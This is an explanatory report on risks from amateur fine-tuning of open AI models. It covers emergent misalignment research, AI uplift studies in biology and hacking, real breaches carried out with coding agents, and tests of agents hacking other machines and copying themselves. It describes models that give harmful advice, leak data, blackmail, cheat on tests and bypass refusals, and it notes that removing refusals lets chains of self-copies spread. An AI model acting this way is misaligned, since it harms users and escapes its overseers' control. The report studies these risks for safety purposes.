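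In all these tests, the models produced harmful output only when someone asked for it. Mara's letter-writing model might help a criminal who got hold of it, but she would probably never see it do anything wrong.

### Harmful answers to harmless questions

Emergent misalignment is stranger, because the model gives harmful answers to people who haven't asked for anything harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) by fine-tuning models on ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

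*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives a fuller account. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The researchers put eight open-ended questions to the model many times and used another AI model to judge the answers. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

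To find out what caused this, they trained comparison models on three other kinds of examples:

- secure code written in answer to similar requests;
- answers that comply with openly harmful requests;
- the same insecure code, but with a user who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

None of these produced similar behaviour. The researchers concluded that the intent implied by the examples mattered, and that the flaws alone weren't responsible. Someone who supplies dangerous code seems malicious if they secretly give it to a customer, but not if it's for a lesson.

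The comparison also shows that emergent misalignment differs from the removal of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but didn't offer harmful content unprompted. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

The effect was strongest in the most capable models. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were hardly affected. Among the open-weight models in the original study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most strongly. Training on code wasn't necessary to produce it. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, and it often chose numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training GPT-4o on the numbers alone made it misaligned, mainly when a question was laid out like the training examples.

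An office worker like Mara is unlikely to train a model on insecure code or sinister numbers, but she might well train it on bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. Wrong answers in every subject produced broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and subtle errors are the kind Mara would miss.

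But those were deliberate errors generated by a model. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Ordinary mistakes in an office's records may therefore be much less dangerous than the laboratory results suggest.

### Why a narrow task changes so much

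The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on bad answers may strengthen a model's tendency to write as a bad character, or persona. The text a language model first learns from includes the words of villains, swindlers and internet trolls, so it can imitate them, not only the helpful assistant it is later trained to be. Writing as a bad character would affect its answers on every subject, without anyone having to teach it each kind of harm.

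Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They compared patterns of activity in the network before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Because changing the pattern changed the behaviour, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

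Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening just one of these patterns could make as many as 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can locate the bad persona in a model before it becomes misaligned. If so, Mara's fine-tuning would only have to bring out something the developer's training had already put there.

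The idea about implied intent fits this account well, since intent could determine which character the model takes on. But one of the comparisons supporting that idea is weaker than it first appeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples did become misaligned, but only when a question contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational.

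*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It suggests testing this by protecting that ability during harmful fine-tuning and checking whether the assistant still becomes more harmful.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad effect. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the task just as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

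### How strong the effect is in open models

Fine-tuning open-weight models on insecure code had a fairly weak effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 replication, reports that the fine-tuned Qwen model gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time, and that a third of its answers made little sense. Fine-tuning on harmful advice instead made 40 per cent of answers misaligned, and 99 per cent of answers were coherent. The paper reports the effect even in models with half a billion weights, which are small enough to run on almost any computer.

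The broadest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For each kind, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, *r*, with the rate afterwards, *r*′:

Shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

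A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. For example, if a model deceived people in 50 per cent of answers before training and 75 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 sets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
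| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the bad answers were responsible. Larger models weren't clearly more affected, unlike in the earlier work. Help with weapons of mass destruction, the behaviour most relevant to catastrophe, increased least.

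The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least overall. Developers may have learned to make models more resistant, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because its design is unusual and the training method left a large part of the network untouched. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive despite its low overall score. Ministral-3-14B lost some of its general ability, so part of its high score may reflect poorer answers rather than greater misalignment.

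Other researchers doubt that the effect is as reliable as early reports implied. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a Qwen model but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that weak experimental designs, including those in research on emergent misalignment, can lead people to read too much into what models do. The effect is hard to dismiss because so many groups have now produced it, but its size in one experiment doesn't reliably predict what would happen to Mara's model.

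### Cures that may only hide the problem

Early results suggested that misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. After about 200 examples, the misalignment no longer appeared in their tests. Good examples on unrelated subjects also worked.

Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery, after just 40 examples, and the model then seemed harder to misalign again. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, much of the apparent recovery disappeared, and the model could be misaligned again.

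More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in a question resembles its bad training examples. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions well, but when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, nearly 9 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

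Mixing insecure code with good conversations gave similar results. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22 per cent when the instructions asked for answers formatted as code. Training on good conversations afterwards didn't fully solve the problem, even with 10,000 of them. A third remedy adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable, so that the examples needn't imply a bad character. That instruction, or a harmless one resembling it, could later trigger the misalignment.

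These remedies are still worth using, because they often removed misalignment from ordinary conversations and made it rarer even when a cue was present. Preventing the misalignment seems harder for the original developer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more text about well-behaved AI to models' initial training made them behave better at first, but did not meaningfully protect them against later fine-tuning on harmful advice.

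### Whether an amateur would notice

Mara would probably test her model by asking it to write a few letters. If she were more careful, she might also check that it still refused to help with crimes. Neither test would be much use, since the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Rao and colleagues also found no strong sign of misalignment when they tested their model on a standard set of harmful requests.

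She would do better to ask the open-ended questions that researchers use, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, unless the misalignment appeared only in response to a particular cue. If 20 per cent of answers were misaligned, she would have about an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one in ten answers. At 6 per cent, the chance would be 46 per cent, and at 0.4 per cent it would be 4 per cent. But she would have to know that such questions were worth asking, and most people who fine-tune a model to write letters have no reason to ask them.

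She could also ask the model about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that, across 15 models, those that chose more harmful intentions when asked about themselves also gave more harmful answers (a correlation of 0.90). This test takes little effort and no expertise, but it is unreliable for a single model. Models misaligned by wrong answers to trivia questions chose the harmful intention 92 per cent of the time on average, compared with only 19 per cent for those misaligned by insecure code.

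Experts can look for the toxic persona inside the network, and Wang and colleagues sometimes detected it before their ordinary tests showed any harm. An amateur is unlikely to run this check unless her fine-tuning software includes it.

### From harmful answers to harmful actions

A model that recommends robbing a bank would not necessarily carry out a crime itself. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" behaviour and acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. To judge the risk from a runaway agent, we need to know what such models do when they have tools.

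In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of agents at work, some of which included hostile acts such as shutting down another agent's program. Dixit then put the fine-tuned model in a simulated workplace where it had a political goal and could leak confidential information. It leaked the information in 24.9 per cent of runs, compared with 4.6 per cent for the original model.

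Removing every hostile act from the records barely helped, and the model still leaked information in 24.6 per cent of runs. When Dixit had an AI model write harmless records from scratch, the rate was 15.5 per cent with one model as the writer and 11 per cent with another. This second case is probably the most realistic accident for Mara, who could easily ask a chatbot to write training examples, read them carefully and find nothing wrong.

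More serious behaviour was rare. The fine-tuned models used blackmail in less than 3 per cent of runs, and none schemed against their overseers in separate tests. Dixit used one base model and a single version of the main scenario, so the exact rates could easily change with different wording.

A well-meaning developer might also train an agent by rewarding it whenever its code passes a test. The agent may learn to cheat, for example by tampering with the test. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a team at the UK's AI Security Institute studied whether learning to cheat makes open-weight models misbehave more widely. The results varied widely. One small model, which had also been trained on documents describing the cheats, misbehaved in 65 per cent of runs of a test about framing a colleague, but in only 4 per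 cent of runs of one about disrupting a monitoring system. In one set-up, the largest model they trained behaved better than before.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov taught two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, to cheat on a wider range of programming tasks. One of them often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But both scored close to zero on the same kind of misbehaviour tests, apart from a fault that Kimi had before training. The researchers also told the models during training that cheating was evil, hoping that cheating anyway would make them worse in general, but it didn't. The models weren't simply immune, since both became emergently misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on bad examples.

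These experiments show that fine-tuning can change an agent's actions as well as its words. None of them shows a model pursuing one harmful goal across many situations, as a takeover would require. A model that acts misaligned only when someone mentions fishing may have learned to behave differently in that context without deliberately hiding anything.

Consistency matters more for a long harmful plan than for leaking data or deleting a database, which can take only one bad step. If a plan needed ten harmful steps and the model took each with an independent chance of 20 per cent, it would complete the plan about once in ten million attempts. The steps probably wouldn't be independent, because an agent reads its own earlier work and may stay in character, so the true chance could be much higher. Even so, a model that gives harmful answers alarmingly often in conversation may not persist with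 a long harmful plan.

Agents built on the same faulty model would share its fault, so a phrase common in their work might trigger many damaging accidents at about the same time. To cause a catastrophe, the agents would also need the ability and access to do something much worse, and nothing in these experiments suggests that well-meant fine-tuning gives them either.

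## How far AI helps untrained people in biology and hacking

In an assisted attack, removing a model's refusals helps only if its answers make up for what the attacker doesn't know. Mara could ask her altered model anything, but she would still have to understand the answers and act on them. In biology, researchers have tested how well novices do this by giving them the same tasks with and without AI. In hacking, the best evidence comes from records that criminals left where investigators could find them.

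In February 2026, two groups published biology studies whose results seem to conflict. One found that AI barely changed how many novices completed a series of laboratory tasks, while the other found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods, but half came from biological fields, which means many knew more biology than Mara does. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, which made them a little more like an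 open model with weakened safeguards.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they used was harmless. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

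The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

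The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that the models would help a few more people succeed.

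In the secondary results, people with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, though this could still be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

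Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that the models helped a little and probably didn't triple the chance of success.

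### Biology problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them usually did one longer task, either with AI or without it. The most demanding tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

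With AI, the novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues also report that the novices were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure fits better as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups, and they describe the interval as one for an odds ratio. The improvement is large on either measure, though the novices still got most answers wrong.

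On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts also tried. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had plenty of time, so this doesn't show that a novice with AI is as good as a virologist.

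About 90 per cent of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, even though most of the models were closed. Removing the refusals from an equally capable open model would probably have made little difference to them.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
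| Measure of success | Completing three laboratory tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Effect of AI | 0.79 times the success rate | 4.16 times as accurate, probably an odds ratio |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

### Why the results differ

A novice at a computer only has to produce the right answer, but in a laboratory they also have to carry it out by hand, which is harder to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

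Novices using AI struggled with the models' mistakes as well as with the manual work. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. They had much more trouble assembling pieces of DNA. The AI group needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, but the models often made mistakes that a specialist might have caught. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

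The two studies also measured success differently. To complete a laboratory task, a person had to get a long series of steps right, and AI could help with many of them without the person finishing the task. In the computer-based study, a right answer usually counted even if the person got the next one wrong. The results conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures, because the laboratory group with AI also did better on most individual steps.

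AI may also help less when people already have a good source. In one computer-based task, the novices received a published paper containing the main method, and those with AI scored slightly lower (53.4 per cent) than those without it (58.2 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices could already get much of the help they needed from the paper. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

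Even so, help with tasks done at a computer could matter to an attacker. Suppose a project needs both a correct plan and competent laboratory work, and AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 5 to 17 per cent but leaves the chance of competent work at 6.6 per cent. The chance of getting both right would more than triple, from about 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt this calculation, because its participants had to plan their work too, and AI didn't noticeably increase the number who finished.

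*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This is plausible, and would mean that AI helps a biology student more than it helps Mara. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and didn't find it, but their trial was too small to settle the question.

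### What stronger models may change

Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and materials, which would remove one of the main obstacles in the trial, but they may help less when someone needs to see a technique demonstrated.

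Novices may also have to do less as models get stronger. In the computer-based study, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. An agent that did all the computer work might therefore help Mara more than a chatbot whose answers she had to select and combine. She would still have to do the physical work herself, unless she had access to automated equipment or a skilled accomplice.

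Practice with AI might not help a non-expert much. In the laboratory, people in the AI group who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures for them to examine, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. But forty per cent of the group never uploaded a picture, which suggests that they were missing useful help.

In a larger study of planning, published in July 2026, Amazon tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the model and others with only an internet search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which people had used AI.

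In biology, the model provided no "material" uplift. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they used AI to revise an old one. Experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in 19 per cent of the biology plans people made with its help, but this was not enough for material uplift. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and in a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

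Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the grades are only the experts' opinions of what might work. The study also left out people with no relevant training, since participants in the biology part had to have passed at least one college course in the subject.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent but narrower test of open models. Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, in November, Reflection AI ran a small planning test in which novices with Beam did not do significantly better than novices with Kimi K3. This suggests that Beam adds little risk beyond that of models people could already download, but it does not show how much either model would help someone who had been relying on a search engine.

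### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

No trial can directly measure how likely an epidemic is, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

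In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put this risk at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research, and the general forecasters gave similar answers. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher.

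The institute collected these forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. AI has since become much better at this kind of test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on one such test, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. The comparison was with individual virologists, not a top team, but the condition the experts considered no longer seems remote.

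They made their forecasts before the laboratory trial showed how poorly a test score predicts what novices can do. In a separate survey before that trial, experts and skilled forecasters greatly overestimated both the novices and the models, expecting 12 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. That error is a reason to treat the 1.5 per cent figure cautiously, though a forecast about 2028 also has to allow for much better models. The forecast question also covered every human-caused epidemic, so we can't tell from the answer how much of the risk comes from amateurs.

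*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a complex virus, and also helped people plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Another version of the report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. Both versions rely on a simple model and a good deal of judgement.

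The laboratory trial provides a rough check on the assumed increase of 10 percentage points. Its best estimate was that AI didn't increase the number of people who finished. But at the top of the confidence interval, about 17 per cent would have finished with AI, nearly 11 points more than without it. So an increase that large looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but the trial doesn't rule it out. The participants were also given a laboratory and materials, which a lone attacker would have to arrange.

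### The amateur who breached 14 companies

Hacking involves no laboratory work, and an agent can usually find out at once whether its latest attempt succeeded. A novice may therefore be able to leave much more of the job to AI. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security research group OALABS, describes a man who seems to have done this. He broke into a server and used it to run coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against other targets. The server's owner noticed, copied his files and gave them to OALABS. The files contained records of more than 1,000 sessions and evidence that he had breached at least 14 companies.

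He usually gave the agents vague instructions and let them work out the rest. They looked for weaknesses, wrote software to exploit them, and collected passwords and other data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that he "did not need to be an expert operator".

But he probably knew more than Mara. He could work with remote servers, and he had taken over other people's Claude installations, apparently as a habit. The researchers inferred his lack of skill from his instructions and mistakes, and didn't test what he could do without AI. His case is strong evidence that AI did most of the technical work, but weaker evidence that a person with no computing background could have done the same.

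He may also have gained very little. Claude estimated how much money he could make from the stolen data, and he eventually obtained a list of criminal ways to profit from it, but OALABS found nothing in the logs to confirm that he sold any data or stole any money. The agents refused only ten times, mostly at this stage. Nine of the refusals came from Claude and one from OpenAI's Codex, and he got around most of them.

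He made several mistakes that revealed his identity. He ran the agents on somebody else's server, which left their complete records with its owner. He had also asked Claude to improve his CV, which included his full name, location and education. Later, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

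### Over 100 breaches at about $50 each

A much larger campaign began on 25 September 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found it while searching the internet for control panels that hackers had accidentally left public. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries Reuters' report, says that one person's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and succeeded at over 100. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful attack typically took the agents about 23 hours.

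Fagerland estimated that the AI had cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful breach. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian-language account, reports that he put the average cost of an attempt at about $5 and the success rate at about 10 per cent. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would cost $110 and give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one breach. In the argument from numbers, the risk grew with the number of people who tried, but here one person could make more than a thousand attempts.

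This hacker's level of skill is unclear. A short instruction could come from a novice with nothing to add or an expert who knew exactly what to ask for. The hacker was probably not a complete beginner, because the instructions outlined their preferred methods of attack. Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' work and called it "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that it was beyond someone who merely runs other people's attack programs. That assessment is better evidence of the agents' skill than of the hacker's.

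Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said that the affected site held only product support information. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to steal money later. The breaches may therefore have produced little profit by the time Fagerland found them, though another hacker he observed stole a large collection of credit card data.

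The exposed control panels let Fagerland watch the attacks as they happened. The panels also contained passwords and other secrets, which anyone else who found them could have taken. Fagerland confirmed that 11 per cent of the secrets he found still worked.

### Whether attackers have used altered open models

The amateur in the OALABS case used closed models, and the campaign NorForge found seems to have used a mix of open and closed models. Both cases show that AI can help people break into computers, but neither shows what fine-tuning adds.

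The campaign came closer to using only an open model. A label in its records suggested that the hacker had combined Anthropic's coding program with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Reflection AI lists among open models. If so, the open model may have chosen the steps while Anthropic's program carried them out. TechRadar notes that the exact combination is very hard to determine. Fagerland based the estimate on token costs, which suggests that the hacker paid a service to run the model rather than running a private copy. None of the accounts mentions any change to the model's weights.

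Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on records that Cisco's security researchers collected from hackers of all skill levels, most of whom also used closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that this evidence comes from people who made mistakes and from the traces that cloud-based AI leaves behind. Attackers who run a model privately may therefore be missing, so the records don't show that attacks with altered open models are rare.

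Attackers may also have had little reason to alter a model. The amateur met ten refusals in more than 1,000 sessions, which hardly slowed him down, and an altered open model might have been less capable than the closed ones he stole. According to an editor's note in the OALABS report, people could probably repeat his attacks with less restrictive models, such as Kimi.

### Whether incompetence limits the harm

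The two hackers' mistakes led investigators to them, but only after the breaches. OALABS' records show that the amateur took over a developer's copy of Claude in February 2026, and the researchers learned of his activities months later. Catching an attacker afterwards may prevent the next attack, but it would not undo the harm if the first one had caused an epidemic.

These cases are also a biased sample of attackers. Investigators found these people because they were careless, so more careful attackers may be missing. Novices who tried and failed to break into anything are also missing, because they left no victims to report them. So nobody can work out from these cases what share of untrained people succeed.

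In February, OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI tools to compromise security equipment in 55 countries, largely because its owners had left basic weaknesses in place. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a lone attacker who used closed models to help take hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. It isn't clear how skilled either person was. Both cases show that one person with AI can now do harm on a national or international scale, though neither attack came close to a catastrophe.

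Agents make careless mistakes too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered one attack because the agent had accidentally made its files public. The agent could carry out an attack from start to finish, but the campaign had limited effects. Giving more of the work to AI may therefore prevent mistakes caused by the person's ignorance, but the AI can still make mistakes of its own.

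The attacker's goal also matters. The amateur in the OALABS case seems to have struggled most with turning stolen data into money. Someone who only wanted to cause damage could skip that stage, so his failure to profit doesn't show that such a person would have failed. But breaking into a company's website is far easier than causing lasting damage to a power grid or a hospital system, and neither hacker seems to have tried anything like that.

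Mistakes are more likely to stop an attack before it harms anyone else in biology than in hacking. In the computer-based study, novices with AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time even when they said they were completely certain. Someone that overconfident could spend months on a plan that was never going to work. A hacker's agent can fail nine times, at about $5 each time, and succeed on the tenth attempt without the person learning anything, whereas a novice can lose days of work to each failed laboratory experiment.

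## Whether an agent set loose could escape its operator's control

The hackers' agents did roughly what the hackers wanted. Mara's agent didn't, and copies of it were still running after she had turned off her computer and closed her server account. To outlast its operator like this, an agent needs:

- somewhere to run, which means a machine with powerful chips if the agent takes its whole model along;
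- money for computing, or a way to steal it;
- the ability to copy itself to another machine and start the copy;
- a way to survive once people notice it and try to remove it.

Researchers have tested copying far more than the rest. An agent can be good at copying itself and still have nowhere to go.

### Copying a whole model

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models from eight families. Most are open-weight, because a model can start a separate copy of itself only if people can run it on their own machines. One model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the environment where the copy would run.

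Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, added the step of breaking into another machine. Given a single instruction and no further help, an agent had to get in, transfer a model's weights and the agent program, and start a copy that answered questions. The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, which stay with their developers, so they copied those of the largest open model.

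| Model | Refused | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 56% | 33% | 15% |

These abilities are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, managed only 6 per cent. The open models often failed after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the other machine in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. Air and colleagues mostly blame practical problems, such as transfers that took too long. They didn't fine-tune any model for the task.

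They also showed that a copy could make further copies. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time. Nobody helped it after the first instruction. But a chain like this may be rare. In laboratory tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19, 9 and 6 per cent of runs, excluding refusals, at the first, second and third steps. If those rates can be multiplied, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps.

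Refusals would end most chains of copies even sooner, because a copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies. At the third step, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. Removing a model's refusals, which an amateur like Mara can do, could therefore let a runaway agent spread further, even if the change adds no skill.

### Somewhere to go

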